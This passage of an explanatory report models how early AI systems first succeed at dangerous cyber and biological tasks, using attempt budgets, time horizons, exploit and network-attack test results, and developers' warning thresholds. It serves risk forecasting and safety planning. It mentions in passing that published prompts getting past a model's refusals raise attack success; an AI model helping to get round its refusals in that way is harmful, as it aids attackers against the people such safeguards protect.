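| 1,000 | 0.069% | −7.3 | 14.5 months | 17.3 months |

Making ten times as many attempts lengthens the lead by only 4.6 months, so a rough estimate of N is enough. The rate of progress, s, matters far more, because halving it doubles every lead in the table. Better elicitation brings forward the dates of both first success and reliable success. The lead stays the same if elicitation adds the same log-odds to every model, and shrinks if newer models gain more. AISI found that newer models did gain more when it raised its token limits.

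### The same calculation with time horizons

Few dangerous tasks have measured success rates for several successive models, so forecasters often use METR's time horizons instead. METR runs each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and records how long the tasks take people. It then fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of task length, and derives the horizon from that curve. When METR adopted a new set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 models, and most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. Its June estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, with cheating counted as failure.

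To get a lead from horizons, the forecaster works out how long a task can be before its success rate falls to p_N. If that length is R times the 50% horizon, and horizons double every D months, then

lead = D × log2(R)

This assumes that horizons at different success rates grow at the same pace. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found similar doubling times for the two success rates they could measure well, 207 days at 50% and 204 days at 80%. The 50% horizons were four to six times as long as the 80% horizons. The examples below use a faster pace, with horizons doubling every four months.

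R depends on how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest answer, an equal chance of failure in every minute of a task, where minutes measure how long a person would take. The 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life, and doubling a task's length squares the success rate:

success rate = 0.5^(t / T50)

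Here t is the task's length and T50 is the 50% horizon. Setting the success rate to p_N gives R = ln(1/p_N) / ln 2, which is 10.5 for 1,000 attempts. That is 3.4 doublings, or about 14 months. The model makes sense if a long task is a chain of steps and failing any step fails the task. Ord compared this model with METR's curve on charts for six AI models and judged that it fitted about as well overall, though he did no formal test.

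METR's logistic curve has the form

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / T50)^β)

If the 80% horizon is one fifth of the 50% horizon, β is ln 4 / ln 5, or 0.86. A success rate of 0.069% then corresponds to a task about 4,700 times as long as the 50% horizon, which is 12.2 doublings, or 49 months. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the half-life model predicts even odds of success within 1,000 attempts on a task of about 120 hours, or three working weeks. The logistic curve predicts the same odds on a task of about 26 years of full-time work, which is hard to believe.

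### Why the data can't choose a curve

A third curve gives a third answer. The Weibull curve adds one parameter, κ, to the half-life model:

success rate = 0.5^((t / T50)^κ)

When κ is below 1, the risk of failure per minute falls as the task goes on. A κ of 0.70 puts the 80% horizon at one fifth of the 50% horizon, so this curve matches the logistic at both success rates that METR reports.

| Attempts (N) | Half-life model | Weibull, κ = 0.70 | Logistic, β = 0.86 |
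|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.9 times T50, 8 months | 6.9 times, 11 months | 21 times, 18 months |
| 100 | 7.2 times, 11 months | 16 times, 16 months | 320 times, 33 months |
| 1,000 | 10.5 times, 14 months | 28 times, 19 months | 4,700 times, 49 months |

On a task five times as long as the 50% horizon, the Weibull curve predicts 12% success and the logistic curve predicts 20%. Over eight runs, the expected difference is less than one success. At 28 times the horizon, the predictions are 0.07% and 5%, which would be easy to tell apart, but testing GPT-5.6 Sol at that length would require tasks of about 320 hours. Kwa and colleagues did not have enough data to measure horizons confidently even at 95% success.

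*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reviews later attempts to fit these curves. In one of them, Fergus Hamilton estimated κ to be between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, which would give leads of 15 to 23 months for 1,000 attempts. Ord concluded in February 2026 that agents probably don't have a constant half-life, and that their failure rate declines during a task.

The doubling time is also uncertain. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon on its cyber tasks doubled every eight months, then revised the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. Under the half-life model, that revision alone cuts the lead for 1,000 attempts from 27 months to 16. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

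### Tasks of equal length are not equally hard

All three curves are averages over many tasks, and tasks that take people the same time can vary greatly in difficulty for a model. When difficulty varies this much, extra attempts solve fewer tasks than the average rate suggests, as the earlier comparison of even and uneven sets of tasks showed, so a lead calculated from the average curve is too long for a typical task.

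Differences in difficulty between tasks can also make a curve look flatter than it is for any single task. Zhao shows that a logistic curve with β of 1 or less could come entirely from tasks that each have a constant half-life, if the half-lives differ. AI systems rarely succeed on hard tasks at long lengths, so the remaining successes come mostly from easy ones, and the failure rate seems to decline. Tasks with rising failure rates could also produce the same curve.

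Repeated runs of the same task help distinguish these cases. If every task has a constant half-life, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task twice as long. If every task is either always solved or never solved, a second run always gives the same result as the first. Zhao measures where a model lies between these cases with a number, written θ here. The task length at which two runs both succeed half the time is the ordinary 50% horizon divided by 2^θ, so θ is 1 in the half-life case and 0 in the always-or-never case.

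Zhao does not calculate lead times, but they follow from the model. A task's success rate there is

success rate = exp(−Z × (t / s)^(1/θ))

where Z is the difficulty of that particular task and s is a scale that grows with the model's horizon. For the success rate to rise from 0.069% to 50%, the quantity after the minus sign has to fall by a factor of 10.5, so s has to grow by 10.5^θ. With a four-month doubling time, the lead on a single task is 13.6 × θ months. (This assumes that a task which is unusually hard for its length stays so for later models.)

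For models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, the median θ was 0.39 in METR's older data and 0.52 in the newer data, giving leads of about five and seven months. In another analysis that Zhao cites, Alfredo Merlet Echavarría found that the horizon for four successes in a row was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, whereas under constant half-lives it would be four times shorter. That finding corresponds to a θ of about 0.6 and a lead of just over eight months, but it is not independent support because it comes from the same METR runs.

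These estimates could easily be wrong. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint, and its main assumptions can't be checked against the data. If runs launched together fail for a shared reason, such as a broken server, tasks look more consistent than they are and θ comes out too low. Comparing only runs from different batches avoids part of this problem. In that comparison, the 95% intervals for θ stayed below 1 for all five leading models in the older data but for only three of five in the newer data. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models in the newer data had an interval wholly below 1. The half-life model's estimate of 14 months therefore remains possible, while the logistic curve's 49 months looks much too long.

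### From two browser exploits to 181

Anthropic has published success rates for several models on one cyber task, which allows a direct check. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 4.6 could turn flaws it had found in Firefox into working exploits. The model succeeded twice in several hundred runs, which cost about $4,000 in total. On 6 March they warned that the gap between finding flaws and exploiting them was unlikely to last very long.

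The lead lasted about a month. On 7 April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a repeat of the experiment. By then Anthropic had turned the task into a fixed test of 250 runs, five for each of 50 groups of crashes. *Firefox 147*, a third-party transcription of Anthropic's charts, gives Opus 4.6 a success rate of 0.8% on this test. Anthropic added results for two more models in its June system card for Mythos 5.

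| Model | Success rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 0.8% | −4.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 72.4% | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (by June) | 8.8% | −2.3 |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | 88.4% | 2.0 |

Opus 4.6 succeeded in 2 of 250 attempts, or 0.8%, which gave it slightly better than even odds of an exploit within 100 attempts. Two months later, Mythos Preview succeeded in well over 50% of attempts. The log-odds of success had risen by 5.8, or about 2.9 a month, nearly six times the rate assumed in the first table. Two successes in 250 are compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 2.9%, but even if the rate was 2.9%, the log-odds rose by more than two a month.

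The lead was longer for anyone without access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners. The log-odds rose by 2.5 in at most four months between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, which was generally available. At that pace, success within 1,000 attempts would come no more than about a year before 50% reliability. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 still substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on the same test.

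A jump as large as the one to Mythos Preview can also leave evaluators without a warning. Success within 100 attempts and 50% reliability are 5.0 apart in log-odds. If each new model gains 5.8 and could start from any point, there is an 86% chance that a model lands between the two. For ten attempts, the distance is 2.6 and the chance drops to 45%. Evaluators who had tried the Firefox task only ten times would probably have recorded no success from Opus 4.6 and then a high score from Mythos Preview.

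Mythos Preview's reliability was also measured on a narrow task. The tests left out the sandbox, which stops an exploit in the browser from reaching the rest of the computer. Almost every successful run used the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed the crashes from those flaws, the success rate fell to 4.4%, according to *Section 3*, part of the same transcription. That is a drop of about four in log-odds, so Mythos Preview was reliable only when those crashes were included. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better without the two flaws. Anthropic suspects that it had recognised them as promising and spent its runs on them, but could not exploit them.

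Progress after the first successes was much slower in another of Anthropic's tests, in which models look for flaws in open-source programs and try to take full control of them. With one run at each of about 7,000 entry points, Opus 4.6 never achieved full control, while Mythos Preview did so on ten targets. In June, on a set of about 830 entry points, Mythos Preview achieved it on 12 targets and Mythos 5 on 13. The success rate was still below 2% two months after the first successes. These rates are averages over different programs, so a few easy targets may account for most of the successes.

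### The 32-step network attack

AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network gives a second sequence, with far fewer runs. AISI reports that Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps over ten attempts and never finished. Of the two versions of Mythos Preview described earlier, the first finished in three of ten attempts and the later one in six. The later version also went to Anthropic's partners, according to The Decoder. Mythos 5 did about as well as Mythos Preview.

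The rise from 30% to 60% is 1.25 in log-odds, and AISI published the two results about a month apart. However, if the two versions were equally good, the nine successes would still be split at least this unevenly 37% of the time by chance. The results also do not show when the lead began. A model with a 6.7% success rate has an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts and fails all ten half the time, so Opus 4.6 may already have reached that rate.

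Partial progress gives a little more information. Ord's model, applied to steps, assumes that every step is equally likely to end the attack. Under that assumption, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps implies that about 22% of attempts finish, and the first Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps implies about 46%. The actual rates were 0% and 30%. Both are lower than predicted, perhaps because the later steps are harder, but ten attempts are too few to rule out luck. This kind of estimate can show that a first success is near, but it will probably be too high.

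On the Firefox task and the network attack, log-odds rose by between 0.6 and 2.9 a month, which gives a lead of about two and a half months to a year for 1,000 attempts. METR's logistic curve implies a rise of only 0.15 a month on any one task, which gives a lead of 49 months. The faster figures fit Zhao's single-task estimates better, but they come from tasks that became well known because models improved so quickly on them. A forecaster with no data on the task could reasonably centre the lead for 1,000 attempts on six to nine months, and should allow for both a single jump and a lead of well over a year.

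### When training turns rare successes into reliable ones

The lead may depend partly on how developers train a base model, which has learned from text but not yet from rewards. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models overtook them when given many. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, and that it narrows the range of problems the model can solve.

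If that holds for dangerous tasks, the first success within a large attempt budget can come before reinforcement learning starts, and its lead over reliable success may last only as long as the training. Raising the success rate from 1% to 50% is an increase of 4.6 in log-odds, which would take nine months at the rate in the first table, but one training run might achieve it in weeks. Evaluators would then get the earliest warning by testing the base model with many attempts.

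Critics dispute how far the result generalizes. Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, objected that a base model with many attempts can reach the right answer to a mathematics problem through faulty reasoning. When they counted only answers with sound reasoning, the trained models kept their advantage. False successes of this kind matter less for an exploit, which either works or doesn't. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model for much longer and reported success on some problems that the base model never solved in any number of attempts. Training of that kind adds ability that testing the base model would not have revealed.

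### Measuring the trend while success is still rare

A forecaster who can measure very small success rates can estimate the rate of progress instead of assuming it. Suppose three successive models succeed in 0.01%, 0.05% and 0.25% of attempts. A test with 20 attempts per model would very probably record no successes for any of them. With enough attempts, the evaluator would see the log-odds of success rise by about 1.6 per model, and could extend that trend to predict that the fourth model after these would pass 50%.

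Hu and colleagues (2023) developed this idea in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. Their method, PassUntil, estimates a model's success rate by sampling answers until a set number pass, then dividing that number by the number of attempts. Stopping at the tenth success overestimates the rate by only about 11% on average, far less than stopping at the first. Before training a model with 2.4 billion parameters, they used success rates from a series of small models to predict how well it would write code, and missed by only 0.05%.

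That result is impressive, but the case was favourable because the models came from one series and differed mainly in size, and a computer could check short programs at almost no cost. Ten successes at a rate of 0.01% take about 100,000 attempts, which would cost $381,000 at the $3.81 per run of Irregular's cheaper challenge. Successive commercial models differ in training methods as well as size, so their success rates may not follow a smooth curve. Even within one series, Hu and colleagues found that some abilities improved too fast for their standard scaling curve to fit. On a task like that, extending the early trend would predict reliable success too late and overestimate the lead.

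## Computing the date of the first crossing

A forecaster can combine estimates of p, the elicitation gap and the rate of progress into a date. If the leading model's log-odds of success are 2 short of what the definition requires and rise by 0.5 a month, the crossing is about four months away. But these numbers are all uncertain, and models come from several developers in separate releases. The forecaster can account for this with a simulation that computes the date thousands of times with different inputs.

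### Simulating the first capable system

To forecast when a system will first be able to succeed within N attempts, the simulation goes through these steps:

1. Draw a value of p for today's leading model from its distribution and convert it to log-odds.
2. Draw an elicitation gap and add it.
3. Draw a rate of progress in log-odds per month.
4. For each developer, draw how far its models trail the leader's, and the dates of its next releases.
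5. For each release, add the progress made by that date, subtract the developer's lag, convert the result to p and calculate pass@N.
6. Record the date of the first release, from any developer, whose pass@N meets the definition.
7. Repeat several thousand times. The share of repetitions with a crossing by a given date is the forecast probability for that date.

Some repetitions will produce no crossing in the period covered. They count as "later", since dropping them would make the forecast too early.

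The table shows one repetition for N = 1,000, where an even chance of at least one success requires per-attempt log-odds of at least −7.27. The values drawn for this repetition are a p of 0.005%, a gap of 1.1 and progress of 0.4 a month. Developer A leads, with B one month behind A and C 5.7 months behind A.

| Month | Developer | Log-odds | p | Success within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
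| 3 | A | −7.60 | 0.050% | 39% |
| 5 | B | −7.20 | 0.075% | 53% |
| 6 | C | −8.68 | 0.017% | 16% |
| 8 | A | −5.60 | 0.37% | 98% |

B crosses first, in month 5, although A is ahead throughout. A's release in month 3 came slightly too early to cross, and its next release came in month 8.

C's lag comes from real tests of hacking skill. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 452* that Lyptus Research found GLM-5, a model whose weights anyone can download, to be 5.7 months behind the best closed models.

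The rate of progress needs a wide distribution. AISI estimated that cyber time horizons double every 4.7 months, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, but the next two models still broke the trend. The starting p and the trend should also come from the same test set-up. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, an upgrade to the scaffold, test environments and token limits in February 2026 raised scores significantly. Epoch re-tested key models and removed the older results from its main chart. A forecaster who combined the two sets of results would have counted the effect of the upgrade as progress in the models.

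### The earliest of several developers

Suppose three developers each have a 50% chance of crossing by month 12. If their dates are independent, the chance that at least one has crossed by then is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If each date also follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of four months, the earliest of the three falls at month 8.6 on average. With five developers, it falls at month 7.3.

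A developer that is far behind makes little difference to the date of the first crossing. In the same example, adding a second developer level with the first brings the average date forward by 2.3 months, while adding one that trails by 5.7 months brings it forward by only half a month.

Real developers buy similar chips and read the same research, so their crossing dates are not independent. If half the variance in the example is common to all three developers, the earliest crossing moves from 8.6 months to 9.6. The simulation should therefore draw the general rate of progress once per repetition, apply it to every developer, and draw separately only what differs between them, such as release dates.

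The forecaster also has to avoid counting this effect twice. AISI fits its trend to the most capable models at each point in time, so the trend already describes the best of several developers. A forecaster who treats it as a typical developer's trend and then takes the earliest of five crossing dates will get a date that is too early. The forecaster should either extend one trend for the leading models or estimate a trend for each developer and take the earliest date.

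### Releases and unreleased models

Even if developers improve their systems steadily, the public sees the improvement in steps. If a developer releases a model every four months, its systems will reach the required level, on average, two months before the next release. If the log-odds of success rise by 0.5 a month, that next model will be about 1.0 above the required level. With 1,000 attempts, this raises the chance of success per attempt from 0.069% to 0.19%, and the chance of at least one success from 50% to 85%.

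The newest release may also be well behind the best model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, concludes that Opus 4.8 does not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. On the Firefox exploit test, Opus 4.8 did far worse than Mythos Preview, which selected partners had received in April. A forecaster who tracked only general releases would have dated 50% reliability at least two months too late. Models can also improve without a change of name, and AISI notes that later versions of the same model can change its estimate of what leading systems can do.

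The simulation needs the date when the developer first has each model, which matters for theft, sabotage and any safeguards required during development, and the date when outsiders can first use it, which matters for misuse. The forecaster can sample the delay between the two dates from the delays in past releases, and allow for some models never being released.

### Dating the first actual success

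The other forecast, of when anyone first succeeds, depends on how many people try. Write n(s) for the number of attempts per month at time s, and p(s) for the chance that each one succeeds. In a short time ds, people make n(s) ds attempts. When p is small, the chance that all of them fail is close to exp(−n(s)p(s) ds). Multiplying these chances together from today to month t adds up the exponents, so the chance of at least one success by month t is

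P(by t) = 1 − exp(−∫ n(s)p(s) ds)

where the integral runs from 0 to t. The integral is the expected number of successes by then, and the chance reaches 50% when that number is 0.69.

Suppose people make 100 attempts a month, doubling every six months, while p starts at one in a million and rises tenfold a year. The product n × p then grows at a rate g of ln 2/6 + ln 10/12, or 0.307 a month. Solving for even odds gives

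median = ln(1 + 0.693 × g / (n₀p₀)) / g

where n₀ and p₀ are today's values. The median is 25 months.

| Month | Attempts per month | p | Chance that someone has succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.0001% | 0 |
| 12 | 400 | 0.001% | 1.3% |
| 18 | 800 | 0.0032% | 7.9% |
| 24 | 1,600 | 0.01% | 41% |
| 30 | 3,200 | 0.032% | 96% |

At the median date, p is only about 0.012%, and people have made about 14,600 attempts in total. If evaluators ran that month's system 1,000 times, they would have an 89% chance of seeing no success. On the same trend, no system has a 50% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts until month 34. A forecast based on 1,000 attempts per system would therefore probably date the capability months after the first real success.

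Making ten times as many attempts from the start would bring the median forward from 25 months to 17.5. Because only the product of n and p matters, a tenfold error in p would also move the date by 7.5 months, in either direction. The shift is ln 10 divided by g, so it is smaller when growth is faster. If the log-odds rose by 0.5 a month, as in the earlier lead-time example, the median would be about 14 months and a tenfold error would move it by less than four months.

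The formula also shows how much a delay in access helps. If attackers could use only open models that trailed the leading models by 5.7 months, p would be about a third as high at any given time. The median date would be only 3.6 months later, because the number of attempts keeps growing in the meantime.

The hardest input to estimate is n. Anthropic has reported disrupting both criminals who used its models for extortion and an espionage campaign that it believes was state-sponsored. These cases show that people try, but not how many attempts went unnoticed. A forecaster will often have to guess n to within a factor of ten, and so should show the date for several values of n.

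A forecast should include a further delay if its question resolves only when evaluators announce a crossing. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model this delay with a formula of the same form, using the sensitivity of tests at each level of danger in place of n × p. In one of their illustrations, making the tests four times as sensitive cut the average delay after a crossing from 1.5 steps of AI progress to 0.5. When they further weakened the less sensitive tests just above the threshold, the chance of missing the crossing rose from just under 10% to 40%. They argue that competition makes such gaps more likely because it leaves developers less time to build tests for more dangerous systems. The figures are invented for illustration, and the model assumes no false alarms.

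### When all attempts share the same error

The formula gives a fairly narrow range if n and p are known. In the example, there is an 80% chance that the first success falls between months 19 and 29. But an error in the estimate of today's p affects every attempt, so making more attempts doesn't average it out.

Suppose today's p is equally likely to be one in ten million, one in a million or one in 100,000. The median hardly changes, at 24 months, but the 80% range nearly doubles in width, running from month 15 to month 34. Averaging the three values of p before using the formula would give a median of 21 months, which is too early because the average comes mostly from the highest value, which has only a one-in-three chance of being right.

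A simpler case shows why formulas for independent attempts mislead here. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that a system can never do a task and that it succeeds on 1% of attempts. The average success probability p is then 0.5%.

| Attempts | Using the average p of 0.5% | Averaging the two outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 50% |

However many attempts people make, the chance of at least one success can't exceed 50%, because there is a 50% chance that the task is impossible. Using the average p is correct only when p varies between attempts, for example because half the attackers use a good scaffold and half a bad one. When the forecaster is unsure of a p that all attempts share, they have to calculate the chance of at least one success for each possible p and then average the results.

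Besides the forecaster's error, real attempts share events that change p for many of them at once. When a software maker fixes a flaw, p falls for everyone who was trying to exploit it, and when someone publishes a prompt that gets past a model's refusals, p rises for everyone. The simulation can include both kinds of event. It can also produce both forecasts at once, because each repetition already contains a series of releases with their success rates. The forecaster only needs to add a draw for n and the dates when outsiders get access. The simulation then draws a random number U between 0 and 1 for each repetition, and the first success occurs when the expected number of successes reaches −ln U.

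### A benchmark forecast and how it turned out

Forecasts of benchmark scores have clear outcomes, unlike most forecasts of dangerous capabilities. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six methods for forecasting these scores. Two predicted a score directly from a model's release date or the computing power used to train it. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, then used that to predict the score. The measure was either the main factor behind a model's results across many benchmarks or its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

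Pimpale and colleagues tested the methods on 38 models by fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. Predicting the benchmark factor from the release date, and then the score from that factor, gave a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. Using Elo instead of the factor gave 9.5 points, and using the release date alone gave 12.5. They chose the Elo method for their forecasts because ratings and release dates are public for nearly all leading models. This method assumes that Elo rises linearly over time and that the log-odds of the score rise linearly with Elo, so the log-odds increase by a constant amount each month. They fitted the time trend only to the leading models, so it already describes the best of several developers' models.

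They made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. For low elicitation, they ran 17 models with one simple agent limited to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. For high elicitation, they added the best results from public leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the time solved about 33% of problems with the simple agent and 62.2% with the best public agent, a gap of 1.2 in log-odds.

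Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best results at the end of 2025 and the median predictions of 421 survey participants. Cybench is a set of professional hacking puzzles. RE-Bench is a set of machine-learning research tasks on which human experts set the baseline score of 1.

| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues for January 2026, low elicitation | High elicitation | Survey median | Best result at end of 2025 |
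|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | no forecast | 1.1 | 1.13, on five of seven tasks |

The high-elicitation forecast was slightly too high for software repair and much too low for hacking. The survey forecasts had almost the same errors on both. Epoch thinks some respondents ignored the existing Cybench trend, or expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores.

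Pimpale and colleagues expected Cybench scores with high elicitation to reach 90% in December 2026, with a 95% interval starting in April 2026. In February 2026, ten months before the central date, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an average of 93% of the puzzles it attempted, per attempt. Anthropic left out three of the 40 puzzles because of technical and time constraints. If the model would have failed all three, its full score would have been 86%, so it may not have quite reached 90%.

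The low-elicitation date for SWE-bench Verified was further off. The forecast for 90% was January 2028, but Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% by 1 September 2026, with a simple agent that averaged 1.09 million tokens per problem. The agents aren't identical, and the problems and solutions are public, so the model may have seen some of them in training. Even so, the forecast was at least 16 months late. With high elicitation, the central date for 90% was March 2026. Steel.dev's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard lists Claude Mythos at 93.9% and Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April, at 87.6%. If those figures are right, the forecast was close for Mythos, which has restricted access, and too early for the best generally available model.

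The error was probably larger at low elicitation because newer models reason at length without any special software, so a simple agent now gets gains that once required an elaborate one. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts could be too cautious because they left out this use of extra computing. They also warned that some of their back-tests covered only two months, which is too short to show how a trend performs over a year or more. They forecast that a model would reach the expert baseline on RE-Bench in December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033. By the end of 2025, a model had passed that baseline on five of the seven tasks.

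A first success within many attempts would come sooner than any of these dates. Epoch found that 87% of SWE-bench Verified problems had been solved by at least one of the models it had run, six points more than the best single model's score. On Cybench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60% of puzzles with one attempt, and Anthropic reports 76.5% with ten. Its successor, Opus 4.5, solved about 80% with one attempt, so allowing ten attempts raised the score almost as much as waiting for the next model. But Sonnet 4.5 with one attempt also beat the older Opus 4.1 with ten, so a single release can matter more than a tenfold increase in attempts.

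RE-Bench results also depend on the budget, so there is no single date when AI matches experts on this benchmark unless the time allowed is specified. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) quotes METR's finding that o4-mini passed the median human expert on five tasks when it had 32 hours in total.

### Forecasts of cyber and biological thresholds

Public forecasts of dangerous capabilities usually leave out the attempt budget. Forecasting AI Futures' *AI and Biological Risk*, written after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, gives median dates for four thresholds. It judged that AI could already help experts acquire known biological weapons. The other median dates were late 2025 for helping novices acquire known weapons, late 2026 for helping experts with novel weapons, and early 2028 for helping novices with novel weapons. The report doesn't specify a number of attempts or a success rate for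 any of the four.

The post shows how much the success rate matters. To estimate when AI could help experts with novel weapons, it extrapolates METR's time horizons to tasks that take people eight hours. It forecast that models would complete half of such tasks by about April 2026 and 80% by about December. The post uses the later date, which suits someone who needs dependable help, but an expert who can recognise and discard bad suggestions might benefit eight months earlier. METR's central estimate of the 50% time horizon for Opus 4.6, released in February, was already 12 hours. The post acknowledges that software tasks are a very weak guide to biology.

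AISI comes closer to stating a budget, since it specifies 2.5 million tokens per task and an 80% success rate for its cyber trend. But it says its fitted curve is not a prediction, and the threshold for serious harm isn't a task length.

Other forecasts concern actual harm. In a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record of predictions, gave 70%. At a constant rate, 62% would be about 4% a year, though less of the risk would fall in the early years if the number of attempts grew. In an earlier study by the same institute, experts' median estimate of the risk of a human-caused epidemic was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if models achieved certain test results.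 This fivefold rise combines any change in p with any change in n, so if models improve and fewer people try than the experts assumed, nobody can tell how to adjust the figure.

Questions with shorter horizons can at least be scored. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether a state would use AI in a cyberattack that disrupted critical infrastructure before July 2026. The crowd's final forecast was 4%, and no such attack happened. This one result is weak evidence of accuracy, because a forecast of 15% would have scored almost as well. A miss in Epoch's survey is more informative. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk level for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons to High during 2025, and it did.

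### If capability jumps

All these methods assume that recent trends continue, but a model may suddenly gain an ability. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 became the first Claude model to solve one of Anthropic's network attack challenges without assistance. Three months later, Opus 4.6 solved all five challenges in that category within 30 attempts each, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it solved all of them without assistance.

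Some jumps come from how people measure progress. Pimpale and colleagues cite research showing that progress can look sudden on one scale and smooth on another. Measuring very low success rates reveals some progress early, but it can't remove every jump. Mythos Preview's gain on the Firefox task was 5.8 even in log-odds, the scale on which progress should look smoothest.

A forecaster can add jumps to the simulation. Suppose a model's log-odds must rise by 5.0 to cross the threshold, and a new release every three months adds 1.0. Without jumps, the fifth release crosses in month 15. If each release also has some chance of gaining an extra 4.0, even the first release could cross.

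| Chance of a jump per release | Crossing at the next release | Crossing by the fourth release | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 months |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 15 months |
| 30% | 30% | 76% | 6 months |

A 10% chance of a jump leaves the median date where it was, but the crossing then has a 10% chance of coming in three months. People preparing safeguards need to see that early risk, so the forecast should give the chance of a crossing at each coming release as well as the median date.

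The chance of a jump can't be estimated precisely from the record. If one of the last ten releases made a clear jump, the 95% interval for the chance per release runs from 0.3% to 45%, which includes both the 10% and the 30% in the table. The forecaster should try several values and say which one the published date uses. Stalls are also possible, so some repetitions should include a year or more of slow progress.

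The best remedy is to replace assumptions with measurements as soon as possible. Developers have an advantage because they can test versions of a model during training. If a version tested two months before release succeeds in 0.5% of attempts, the developer no longer has to guess in the simulation whether that model will jump, and knows that at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed.

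## Setting warning levels and scoring the forecast

Testing a model during training helps only if the developer has already decided which result calls for action. A warning level is such a result, set far enough below the dangerous-capability threshold that safeguards can be ready before a system crosses. The distance between the two is the safety buffer. In log-odds, it has to be at least

buffer = rate of progress × (test interval + time to prepare safeguards)

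The formula covers the worst case, in which a system falls just short of the warning level at one test. Systems then improve for a whole interval before the next test, and they keep improving while the developer prepares.

### How two developers set their buffers

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies this reasoning without numbers. The company sets "alert thresholds" to flag when a model may, before its next full assessment, reach a "critical capability level", the company's term for a dangerous-capability threshold. An alert can be based on test results, expert judgement or other information. The company fully assesses each new frontier model before its first external release, and assesses later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the case that they are safe. If progress makes the buffer too small, the company may test more often or adjust the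 alert thresholds.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the critical level, then draws up a response plan. If the model is far from that level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. This is a reasonable way to correct a badly placed threshold. But a company that moved the threshold after every alert would gradually lose its safety margin below the critical level, so outsiders need to know about each change.

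Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. It also set a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the warning level and the dangerous capability. A model just short of the warning level at one test would have four times as much effective compute at the next, leaving it a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous capability.

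The buffer proved hard to apply. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, because its methods couldn't predict one with confidence. It had also finished its latest round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The revised policy kept the fourfold trigger, extended the deadline to six months and replaced the sixfold buffer with informal estimates of future progress. Anthropic explained that the shorter deadline had pushed its teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

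Whether that exchange was worthwhile depends on how much the extra time improves elicitation. If log-odds rise by 0.5 a month, three more months between tests add 1.5 to the required buffer, so evaluators must use that time to raise the measured log-odds by more than 1.5. Published gains from better elicitation range from almost nothing to 2.8.

The current policy sets deadlines for reports instead of tests. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, it has 30 days to report after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. That determination may come well after the model gains the relevant ability.

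### Why a direct test would take 87,000 attempts

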